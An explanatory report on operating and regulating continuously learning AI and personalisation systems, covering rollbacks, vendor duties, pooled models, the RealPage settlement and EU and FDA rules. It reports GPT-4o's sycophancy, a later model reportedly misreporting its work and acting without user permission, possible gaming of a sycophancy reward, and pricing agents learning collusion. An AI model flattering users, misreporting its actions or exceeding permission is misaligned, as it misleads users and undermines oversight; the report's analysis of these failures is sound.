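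The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes a reply that called part of a plan to sell excrement "pure genius".

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick because OpenAI didn't have to replace the model. Willison suspects that OpenAI removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI had not confirmed this. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

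OpenAI responded fairly quickly, and the rollback was an easy case because the previous version was a fixed model that the company had already run for the public. If OpenAI had been releasing a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, about ten more would have followed between Friday and Sunday night, and some of them would have been trained on people's responses to the flattering version.

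Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises OpenAI for launching "despite recognized issues". That is partly fair, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. But by OpenAI's account, nobody had specifically identified sycophancy in this version before release. The clearer failure is that OpenAI had no release test for it.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to test some updates early with users who volunteered to give feedback.

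The rollback removed the update but not the model's underlying tendency towards sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully addressing the problem would require more substantial changes to training. OpenAI made some of these changes for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The *System Card* also notes that system prompts affect a model's behaviour less than training does, so the Sunday fix could not have been complete.

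On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline result is weaker evidence, because a model trained on a sycophancy score may partly have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

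In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new tests that compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, including a test for emotional reliance. Six months earlier, the company was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of its release process.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it carried on with tasks without the user's permission. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. The 2026 decision is good evidence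 that a model's behaviour can now stop a release, although it concerned different faults from the flattery of 2025.

GPT-5 also brought ChatGPT closer to online learning, because it launched with a router that chose which of several models would answer each message. OpenAI said that the router trained continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. The router resembles a bandit, with the conversation as the context and the choice of model as the action. Checking each new language model would not be enough to show how such a product behaves, because the router can change between releases.

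### What a rollback needs

Personalizer kept overwriting its model with the latest version and did not save old ones automatically, so a client could restore an earlier model only if it had exported a copy before anything went wrong. Microsoft's *How to manage model and learning settings* explains that a client could export the current model through a web page or a program. A client that exported a copy every night would lose at most a day's learning if it noticed the fault before the next export or kept several copies.

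The learning settings need a backup too. Microsoft's *Learning policy and settings* notes that two models trained on the same data with different settings will differ. A client that restored last month's model but kept Auto-Optimize's newer settings would not fully restore the old system.

The Decision Service kept better records. Agarwal and colleagues gave every policy a unique identifier and logged which policy made each choice. They also made the random choices repeatable. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same results. The Decision Service made the seed from the request's reference number and the application's identifier. For example, if the service shows A for numbers below 0.8, B for numbers from 0.8 to 0.9, and C above that, a visitor whose seed produces 0.85 sees B, and a replay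 of the visit will produce B again.

The service also recorded the order in which it learned from responses, because the same records in a different order can produce a different model. An engineer who had this order, the settings and the times when the learning rate was reset could start from a saved checkpoint and rebuild the model as it was at any later moment. Agarwal and colleagues had not tested this with several computers training the model in parallel.

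These records also helped the service recover from crashes. It loaded the last checkpoint and replayed the data that had arrived since, which its message queues kept for up to seven days. But if false data caused the problem, an exact replay will rebuild the same bad model. The operator first has to correct or remove the false records, for example by deleting duplicate purchase reports or using its sales accounts to fill in missing ones.

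An operator can do this only if the log still exists. Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer* gives seven days as the default retention period for logs, but also describes indefinite storage for clients who specify no period. Suppose a new checkout page stops reporting purchases on 1 March and the shop notices on 12 March. A seven-day log would start around 5 March, so every record of that page's sales would be wrong and the shop would have no earlier data to compare them with.

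Clients could choose a longer period. To read the logged data, they had to use a feature called log mirroring, which copied it to their own storage. The right period depends on how long faults take to appear. A shop that learns about bad purchases from returns a month later needs at least a month of logs, preferably more, but keeping them also means storing information about its visitors for longer.

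Finally, the operator has to know which version was good. The most recent checkpoint may already contain the fault, so the operator should label a checkpoint as good only after it has passed its tests and served users for long enough to reveal problems. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that a service could return to its previous policy automatically if the new one did much worse than the old one would have done. At the time, several of their clients planned to add alerts based on such comparisons, but none had them in production. Automatic rollback also needs protection against the false alarms that frequent checking can cause, and confidence sequences can provide it.

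### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring an old model doesn't clean the data that the newer one collected. If the log contains false clicks, the restored model will learn from them as soon as training resumes. However, if a bandit showed the wrong offers but recorded its probabilities and rewards correctly, inverse propensity scoring can still use those records, and deleting them would discard evidence about which offers don't work.

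Language models are harder to retrain after a rollback. Cursor's method for Tab needs user responses to the current model, so Cursor would have to collect new ones for the restored version. Ratings of a flattering chatbot can also skew later training. A thumbs-up for a flattering reply may accurately record what the user liked, so a check for fake or missing data wouldn't remove it. Developers have to decide how much weight to give such ratings.

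A rollback can also remove improvements or bring back old faults. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, so reverting the whole model discarded any that had helped. The restored version was more balanced, but later GPT-4o models still did much worse than GPT-5 on sycophancy.

On a news site, the restored model may be stale. MSN's frozen policy earned less than half as many clicks as a fresh one after two days. If a fault has cut the current model's clicks by 40%, going back to a good model from two days ago could therefore make things worse until learning caught up. On a site as busy as MSN, that could take only minutes. A client with 500 decisions a day would need 130 days to collect the 65,000 interactions that MSN's policy needed to overtake the editors, so a good checkpoint is much more valuable to a small client.

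An update's effects on users may last after the update is undone. In the experiment on X, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to, even after it was switched off. Similarly, if someone quit a job in April 2025 after ChatGPT encouraged the idea, they would not get the job back when OpenAI restored the old model. An operator can at least find out who received the faulty version if it logged which model made each choice. Personalizer's data did not identify users, so the client would need its own record linking reference numbers to customers before it could warn or compensate them.

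### Reverting, freezing or falling back

An operator that discovers a fault has three main ways to limit the damage.

| Response | What users get | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | An earlier model | An update caused the fault and a good checkpoint exists | The model may be stale |
| Freeze | The current model, without further updates | The new data are false but the model is still good | Any existing fault remains |
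| Fall back | The baseline policy | The cause is unknown or the harm is serious | Users lose the benefits of personalisation |

Freezing is the right first response to a sudden burst of fake clicks, because it stops the model from learning from them while engineers investigate. It would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, because that model was already flattering people and wasn't learning from each conversation. A freeze should normally stop only the learning, because if the service also stops exploring, the log will contain less evidence about whether the model has recovered.

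A Personalizer client that wanted to stop experiments during an incident might set exploration to zero. But this would trigger the model reset that Microsoft warned about, and the new model would have at most two days of data to train on. If the fault had begun the day before, much of that data would be faulty. Returning to apprentice mode looks safer, because the service would again give every user the baseline. The client should export the model first, because in apprentice mode the model would start learning to imitate the baseline.

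On MSN, falling back to the editors' ordering would often have been better than reverting to an older model. In the Slate, the editors' ordering got a little under 80% of the learned ordering's clicks, while a one-day-old model got 73% of a fresh one's. The editors' ordering therefore seems to have been at least as good as yesterday's model and far better than one from two days ago, though the two figures come from different tests and are only roughly comparable. Reverting might be the better choice for a shop with a stable catalogue, because most of what its old model had learned would still apply.

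A baseline is useful in an emergency only if somebody has maintained it. Editors who stop ranking stories because an algorithm does it can't produce a good ordering at short notice. A permanent holdout group helps with maintenance as well as measurement, because the baseline has to keep working for the users in that group. Code assistants have less to fall back on. Cursor could switch Tab off and let programmers type unaided, but a product like ChatGPT has no non-AI version, so its operator needs an older model to restore.

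An operator can also use these responses in sequence. A lender that finds its service promoting an unsuitable loan could immediately return everyone to the baseline, remove that loan from the options, and correct the log. It could then retrain from a checkpoint saved before the fault and test the result on a small share of visitors before restoring personalisation for everyone.

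## Who is responsible when one vendor serves many businesses?

The lender in that example would have to find the problem itself, because the company running its learning system may not know what the system is promoting. With Personalizer, the client's software calculated every reward and sent it to Microsoft as a number between 0 and 1. A 1 could mean that somebody had read an article or taken out a loan at 30% interest, and the service learned from both in the same way.

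| | Vendor | Client | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward stands for | Receives only the number | Decides it | Can't see it |
| The options | Receives codes and whatever features the client sends | Writes the list | Sees the one on the page |
| How the model learns | Writes the software and the default settings | Can change the settings and export the model | Can't see it |
| What happens later, such as a missed loan payment | Doesn't find out | Knows, if it checks its own records | Lives with it |

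Clients could see only part of how the learner worked. Personalizer's evaluation reports listed the model's most important features, but clients who wanted to read their own past requests had to have Microsoft copy them to separate storage. They also needed someone who could interpret what they found, and many had bought the service because they had no such person.

It seems reasonable to divide responsibility according to this table. The client should be responsible for the reward and the list of options, because only the client knows what they mean. The vendor should be responsible for the software, the default settings and any fault that shows up only across many clients. Users can complain, but they can't be expected to recognise that an offer on a page was an experiment.

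### Microsoft's rules for Personalizer

Microsoft's guidance put most of the duties on clients. In *Use cases for Personalizer*, Microsoft told them to avoid using the service to rank specific loans, financial products and insurance, because people may be unable to see or dispute the data behind such offers and because it can take years to find out whether a recommendation was good. It also told clients not to use the service to generate content meant to influence opinions on democracy and civic participation. It told them to "carefully consider" using it to recommend schools or courses, because too little exploration could leave people unaware of other options.

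Some uses that Microsoft encouraged raise similar questions. One was choosing each customer's discount to get the best balance of profit margin and sales. A service rewarded for that balance will learn to withhold discounts from people who would buy anyway, so two customers could pay different prices for the same thing. That is much less serious than an unsuitable loan, but Instacart's customers objected to price differences even when the company assigned them at random.

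Microsoft also told clients to test different rewards on past data, run frequent evaluations, archive their models and remove options that nobody should see. Clients that fed the service predictions from another model were to check those predictions for harmful stereotypes. Microsoft warned that using some facts about users could be discriminatory and potentially illegal, and suggested that clients give staff and users a way to report concerns.

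All of this was advice. Microsoft described no approval process, inspection or penalty for clients that ignored it, and the service could not have enforced most of it. A request to rank four loans, for example, had the same format as a request to rank four films. Nothing in the product would have stopped a lender from using it to rank loans, though the lender would still have had its own legal duties.

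Microsoft could also have asked each new client what the reward stood for and checked a sample of requests for features such as an interest rate. This would probably have caught a careless client, though a dishonest one could have renamed the feature. But checking requests requires the vendor to read its clients' data, which many clients would resist.

Vendors still in business divide the work with their clients in other ways. Braze's self-service product has a built-in rule that 5% of the audience must get random combinations, so it is hard to ignore. AWS manages exploration itself in the newer version of its main recommendation method, which stops clients from choosing a reckless rate, but also from choosing a cautious one for a vulnerable audience. Adobe lets clients cap how often an offer appears. Clients of Trajectory, the start-up that retrains language models, approve every update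 before release.

The right to approve updates is formally the strongest of these protections, but its effectiveness depends on whether the client can test them. A legal software company can ask its lawyers to try the new version on real documents, while a small shop would probably approve every update.

### Separate models and pooled models

Microsoft kept Personalizer's models so separate that even two belonging to the same client shared nothing.

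This separation slows learning for small clients. A shop with 500 decisions a day would take 130 days to collect as much data as MSN's policy needed to overtake the editors, but 200 such shops pooling their data could collect it in about 16 hours. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since data from a shoe shop may be of little use to a pharmacy, but shops that sell similar things could save months.

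Pooling can also make a small client's service worse. Suppose a large shop supplies 90% of the data and a small one supplies 10%:

| Offer | Click rate at the large shop | Click rate at the small shop | Pooled click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off | 8% | 4% | 7.6% |
| Free shipping | 5% | 9% | 5.4% |

If a pooled model's inputs don't include which shop a visitor is on, it will choose the discount for both shops. The small shop then gets 4% instead of 9%. The vendor can avoid this by adding the shop as a feature, or by starting each client on a pooled model and letting it adapt to the client's own data, though each model benefits less from the pool the more it adapts.

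Faults spread through a pool too. If one shop's checkout page reports every purchase twice, the model will overrate that shop's most popular offer on every client's site. The other clients would find nothing wrong in their own records. Someone planting false clicks needs access to only one client's product, and would pick the one with the weakest security.

A pooled service can also leak what one business has learned to its competitors. A shop may spend months finding out which offers work on which customers, losing sales and showing visitors worse offers in the process. A competitor that joins the same service benefits from that knowledge on the day it signs up. With language models, the training data itself could leak. Tencent Cloud's method trains on the code that programmers eventually write, so a model shared between companies might reproduce one company's private code in another's editor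 unless the vendor filters it out.

### One default, many clients

Separate models can fail together if they run on the same software with the same settings. Personalizer's Auto-Optimize feature replaced a client's learning settings when estimates from past data favoured others. Microsoft turned it on by default for every new model while it was in public preview, when the company expected to keep changing its methods. Microsoft especially recommended the feature to businesses that host many online shops, because it saved them from tuning each shop's model by hand. At those businesses, one person's decision to leave Auto-Optimize on would affect every shop and all its customers.

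Suppose a fault in the automatic search reduced each client's clicks by 2%. A shop with 500 visits a day and a click rate of 6% would expect 900 clicks in a 30-day month and would get about 882. Chance alone often moves the monthly total by 50 in either direction, so the shop could not detect the loss. Across 1,000 such shops, the loss would be 18,000 clicks out of 900,000, about ten times as much as chance could plausibly explain. The vendor could confirm the cause by leaving the feature off for half of the shops.

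So some faults are visible only to the vendor. But Microsoft also promised that a client's model would not share information about events, features or models with other models, with Microsoft or with third parties. This promise is good for privacy, but read literally, it might also have prevented Microsoft from adding up figures across clients, which no other company could do. A vendor could keep most of the privacy by collecting only each client's total reward, as a percentage of its baseline.

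The safest way to introduce a default is to give it to a few clients first and compare their results with everyone else's. Microsoft let the dates of Auto-Optimize runs vary. This would have spread the effects of a fault over time, but it would also have made the fault harder to recognise, because clients' results would have dipped in different weeks.

### When everyone relies on the same system

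Sharing a system can do harm even when it works as intended. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and each can use either its own staff's ranking or one from an algorithm that both can buy. The staff at the two firms make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

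For example, suppose there is one strong candidate and two weak ones, and each firm is equally likely to choose first. A firm's own staff rank the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

If both firms rely on their staff, the first to choose hires the strong candidate half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm judges independently and prefers her to the remaining weak candidate 65% of the time. Her chance of getting a job is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%, and each firm's chance of hiring her is about 41%. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 47.5% and the other's falls to 38%. The other firm then switches too, because that raises its chance to 40%. But now the strong candidate misses out whenever the algorithm ranks her last, and her chance of a job is only 80%.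 Each firm is therefore less likely to hire her than when both relied on their staff, even though each chose the better tool.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for a broad class of ranking errors, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off together. A shared algorithm that is accurate enough will still be better for everyone. The result also depends on firms competing for something scarce, so it applies more naturally to lenders choosing borrowers than to most of the services described here. Two news sites, for example, can both show the same article.

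In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly reject about 1 applicant in 1,000. If all three actually wrongly reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

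They found that training different models on the same data reliably raised this ratio on standard algorithmic fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compared only groups could underestimate it. When the models shared a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), the results were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

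These experiments used existing datasets rather than measuring services in use, but they suggest that pooled personalisation carries more of this risk than separate models do. A customer who gets a poor offer from one shop can usually try another. But if both shops use a model trained on the same pool of data, and it has wrongly learned that people like her never respond to discounts, the second shop will make the same mistake.

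### RealPage and the price of rent

The best-known legal dispute over a shared pricing service concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US government and several states sued RealPage under antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six of its clients, all property management companies, as defendants.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the rent-setting software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The government alleged that it was also designed to push rents up. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, and could go above the ceiling but not below the floor.

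RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says the confidential data included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones, and it believes that using them led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. No trial has tested the allegations or RealPage's defence.

The case has had different outcomes for different plaintiffs:

- The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a judge had signed off on the deal.
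- Renters had brought a separate class action. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October. The companies that settled also deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settlement's official website.
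- The states' case continues. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the state announced on 2 October that a court had refused to throw it out.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage's software uses one model to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat and two to predict whether an existing tenant will renew. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand, then recommends a rent. This is ordinary prediction from past data, and nobody has shown that the software used online reinforcement learning. But the government objected to whose data the software used and how it treated competing landlords, and the same objection could apply to a pooled bandit that set prices.

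The settlement is useful because it sets specific rules for pooling data. It separates "runtime operation", when the software recommends a rent for a particular building, from "model training". At runtime, RealPage generally can't use confidential data from other owners' buildings. It can train models on that data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. Its existing models aren't allowed to distinguish between places smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data aren't allowed to distinguish between places within the country at all.

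RealPage's software starts slowly in a new building, as a bandit does in a small shop, because the building has no history. The settlement therefore makes an exception for buildings with less than two years of records. If the owner has no comparable building with enough records, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same data for competing owners in one area. A vendor of personalisation services could similarly start new clients with data from businesses they don't compete with.

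An online learner could hardly work under the 12-month rule, because it is designed to learn from recent data. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that the terms reflect the facts of the rental market, so they don't bind other industries. But a vendor that learned prices online from competing clients would be doing almost exactly what the terms prohibit.

Other terms return decisions to the landlords. If the software accepts its own recommendations automatically, each landlord must set its own conditions for this. RealPage can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one. The landlord must choose any limit on how far rents can move, and the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Under such rules, a vendor couldn't move many landlords' rents by changing one default.

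The settlement also includes enforcement, which Microsoft's guidance lacked. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years at the company's expense, and the government can inspect the source code. The judgment lasts seven years, but after four the government can end it by giving notice that it is no longer necessary or in the public interest.

Clients have duties too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, bars the company from using software that trains on other owners' confidential data unless the software meets the terms of RealPage's own settlement. If Willow Bridge buys from a vendor other than RealPage, it must get a certificate of the product's compliance from the vendor and send it to the government. Any client of a learning service could ask for something similar in its contract, such as a signed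 statement of whose data train the model. A client that can't inspect the learner would then have a written promise to rely on.

### Learning algorithms that kept prices high

Separate algorithms can also reach high prices without a shared vendor, at least in simulation. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs compete as sellers of similar products. In each round, a program was given both prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices and received its profit as a reward. The programs could not communicate with each other and had no instructions to cooperate.

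The researchers measured the result on a scale from ordinary competition to a perfect cartel:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the sellers earned no more than competitors would, and 1 if they earned as much as a single company that owned them all. In most of the simulations, Δ settled between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main set-up, it fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

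Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The first program lost more from the price war than it had gained from the cut. The two programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep their members from lowering prices.

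The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, in a market with constant demand. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than a thousand years, although a shop that changed it every minute might need only about a year. The programs also gave weight to future profit, and prices fell when the researchers reduced that weight. A contextual bandit considers only the current reward, so the risk of a price war next week doesn't affect its choices. This route to high prices is therefore unlikely for the simplest services, but not for a learner that plans ahead.

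### When the vendor closes the service

A client that depends on a vendor can also lose the service altogether. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and gave existing clients about three years to leave. Its *Ending Support in 2026* lists the retirement date as 1 October 2026, after which there would be no security updates or technical support. All of Microsoft's notices about Personalizer give the same date, but the list was published in advance, so it doesn't confirm that the servers were shut down that day.

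Clients had no obvious replacement for Personalizer. Thevaril, whose website used it to recommend articles, asked on Microsoft's forum for another service that could learn from readers' responses (*Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*). A Microsoft employee pointed him to Azure Machine Learning, a general set of tools for building models. Microsoft had another hosted recommendation service, Azure Intelligent Recommendations, but scheduled it to close before Personalizer, on 31 March 2026. Microsoft attributed that decision to a change of strategy with "the onset of the copilot era" and said it had no equivalent service to offer.

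Microsoft eventually recommended that Personalizer clients use microsoft/learning-loop, an open-source project they can run themselves. Clients could take with them the current model, the learning settings and any logs they had copied to their own storage. Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer* describes the service as powered by Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, so the exported model should at least not have depended on closed-source software.

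The logs were probably the most valuable of the three for a shop with a stable catalogue. They recorded the probability of each choice, so the shop could use them to train a replacement and estimate its performance before any customer saw it. But a client that had never turned on copying had no logs to take, and one that turned it on in the last week had very few.

A client that moves to the open-source project takes over the vendor's work. It has to keep the servers running, install security fixes, match rewards to choices, delete old data on time and save models before they are overwritten. Somebody also has to check each new version of the software, which Microsoft used to do for every client. In return, the client, which knows what the reward means, can read the code that learns from it. This is a good exchange for a business with engineers. A shop that chose Personalizer because it had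 no engineers would be safer with another vendor, or with an offer chosen by its marketing team, provided somebody has kept that choice up to date.

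## What does the law require?

A shop that changes vendors, or runs the learning software itself, keeps most of its legal duties, because the law applies mainly to the business that decides how to treat a customer. Which rules apply usually depends more on the system's purpose than on how often it learns. A service that ranks job applicants will face many special rules even if it updates only once a year, whereas few apply to a news-ranking service, even one that updates every five minutes.

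### Assessing a system that keeps changing

The strictest rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. According to National Law Review, the list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It does not include choosing news stories or shop offers, so most personalisation falls outside these rules.

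The high-risk list includes placing targeted job advertisements, so it covers a bandit that decides who sees which vacancy. It also includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes. But a bandit that promotes whichever loan gets the most applications doesn't necessarily evaluate applicants' creditworthiness. The lender in the earlier examples might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its mistakes could cost borrowers a lot of money.

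Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the vendor) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks things like risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, with no outside body involved.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Online learning would be practically impossible if every change a system learned from its users could count, so Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128,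 the provider must also have assessed them.

For example, the provider of a bandit model for a job site might declare that the model updates hourly, explores on 5–15% of visits, and keeps the difference between men's and women's chances of seeing a well-paid vacancy below a stated limit. *Update Opacity* (2026) calls such a permitted range an "update envelope". An hourly update within the envelope needs no new assessment, but the model would probably need one if the site began using it to score applicants.

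Many cases are less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer uses the vendor's controls to lower the cut-off for its shortlist, the risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. The same would be true if a client changed its learning settings. A client that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and has to do the new assessment.

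The provider also chooses how broad the plan is. A narrow plan means frequent reassessment, and a very broad one permits almost any change. CERRE argues that changes must at least stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that if continuous learning was not foreseen and tested in the assessment, any resulting change in behaviour could be a substantial modification.

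An update can stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate surgical risk and a second to warn staff when patients on the ward are getting worse. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's alarms depend on the first one's scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A bandit whose context includes another model's predictions has the same weakness.

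Frequent updates also make it harder to state a system's accuracy, which providers must do in the instructions for use. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that for a retrained system this figure should describe the training procedure, because one checkpoint's accuracy doesn't describe the next's. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Online learning releases and tests each update at the same time, and CERRE finds it unclear which category A/B tests on users fall into.

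None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for systems in regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Routine learning probably doesn't change a system's design, so vendors have a reason to launch before the duties start.

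One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and says the amendment mostly provided more time.

### Controlling feedback loops

Article 15(4) is the AI Act's most direct rule on online learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

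Suppose a job site shows engineering vacancies mostly to men because men clicked on them more often. Women seldom see the vacancies, so they seldom click, and the model gets little evidence that many of them would be interested. Showing the vacancies to some women at random would help to correct this, provided the site logged the probability of showing each vacancy and adjusted for it. Such exploration has a downside for users, but here it also helps an operator to comply with the law.

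The same article requires protection against outsiders tampering with training data, which would include generating fake clicks. It doesn't specify a method for either problem or an acceptable level of bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and security.

### Would the American rules for medical devices suit personalisation?

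The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

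Plans are optional, and the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that the guidance recommends that manufacturers record any modification that fails its tests and not release it. The main difference from the European approach is that a regulator reviews the plan, whereas most Annex III providers assess their own.

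A similar plan for a lender's bandit might let the model update hourly but restrict it to loans the visitor can afford. It could cap exploration at 5% and require the service to return to the baseline if complaints passed a set level. The regulator would review these limits once instead of reviewing each update, which is essential for a service like MSN's that could release 288 models a day.

Testing is harder to transfer, because an estimate accurate to within one percentage point took about 30,000 visits in the earlier example. A client with 500 decisions a day would need 60 days to collect that many, so it couldn't test an hourly update that way. The plan would have to rely on limits that a program can check immediately, such as the list of options, the exploration rate and the size of each change to the model. Those limits are much less informative for a language model, which has no finite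 list of outputs.

The regulator would also have to examine the reward, because a plan that tested only the number of applications would allow updates that promote harmful loans.

That much scrutiny seems worthwhile for loans, jobs and health advice, but excessive for a shop that reorders its offers. A shop could still write a short plan for its own use. The FDA is still working out how to handle newer systems. In August 2026 it asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

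### Manipulating users

The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025, whether or not a system is high-risk. They cover vendors that sell a prohibited system and clients that use one. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 contains two relevant bans. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

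Under both bans, distorting behaviour can be the system's objective or only its effect. This matters for online learning because a bandit could learn to target people in financial trouble without anyone planning it. The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits that case better, since it doesn't require a "purposefully" manipulative technique. If a lender's bandit steered such people towards loans they couldn't repay, the lender could be breaking the law.

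Proving it would be difficult. So far only simulations have shown systems learning to pick out vulnerable users, and an investigator would need the lender's logs to show that its system had done so. The requirement of significant harm also excludes most smaller manipulations, such as persuading someone to spend an extra €10.

### Telling users and letting them refuse

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and share it with the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms must explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have to change those criteria, unless they are run by small companies. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

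A user who chooses the version without profiling may still be part of an experiment, because a platform could presumably use a non-contextual bandit, which needs no profiles. The largest platforms must also assess risks to society every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. If a system changes a little every hour, there may never be an obvious time to do the second kind of assessment.

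The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever the data relate to an identifiable person, even if only through a cookie. The client is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a "processor" that follows the client's instructions. A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model on several clients' data, can become a controller too.

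The controller needs a legal basis for the processing and must tell people about it. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the controller must then stop using it for that purpose.

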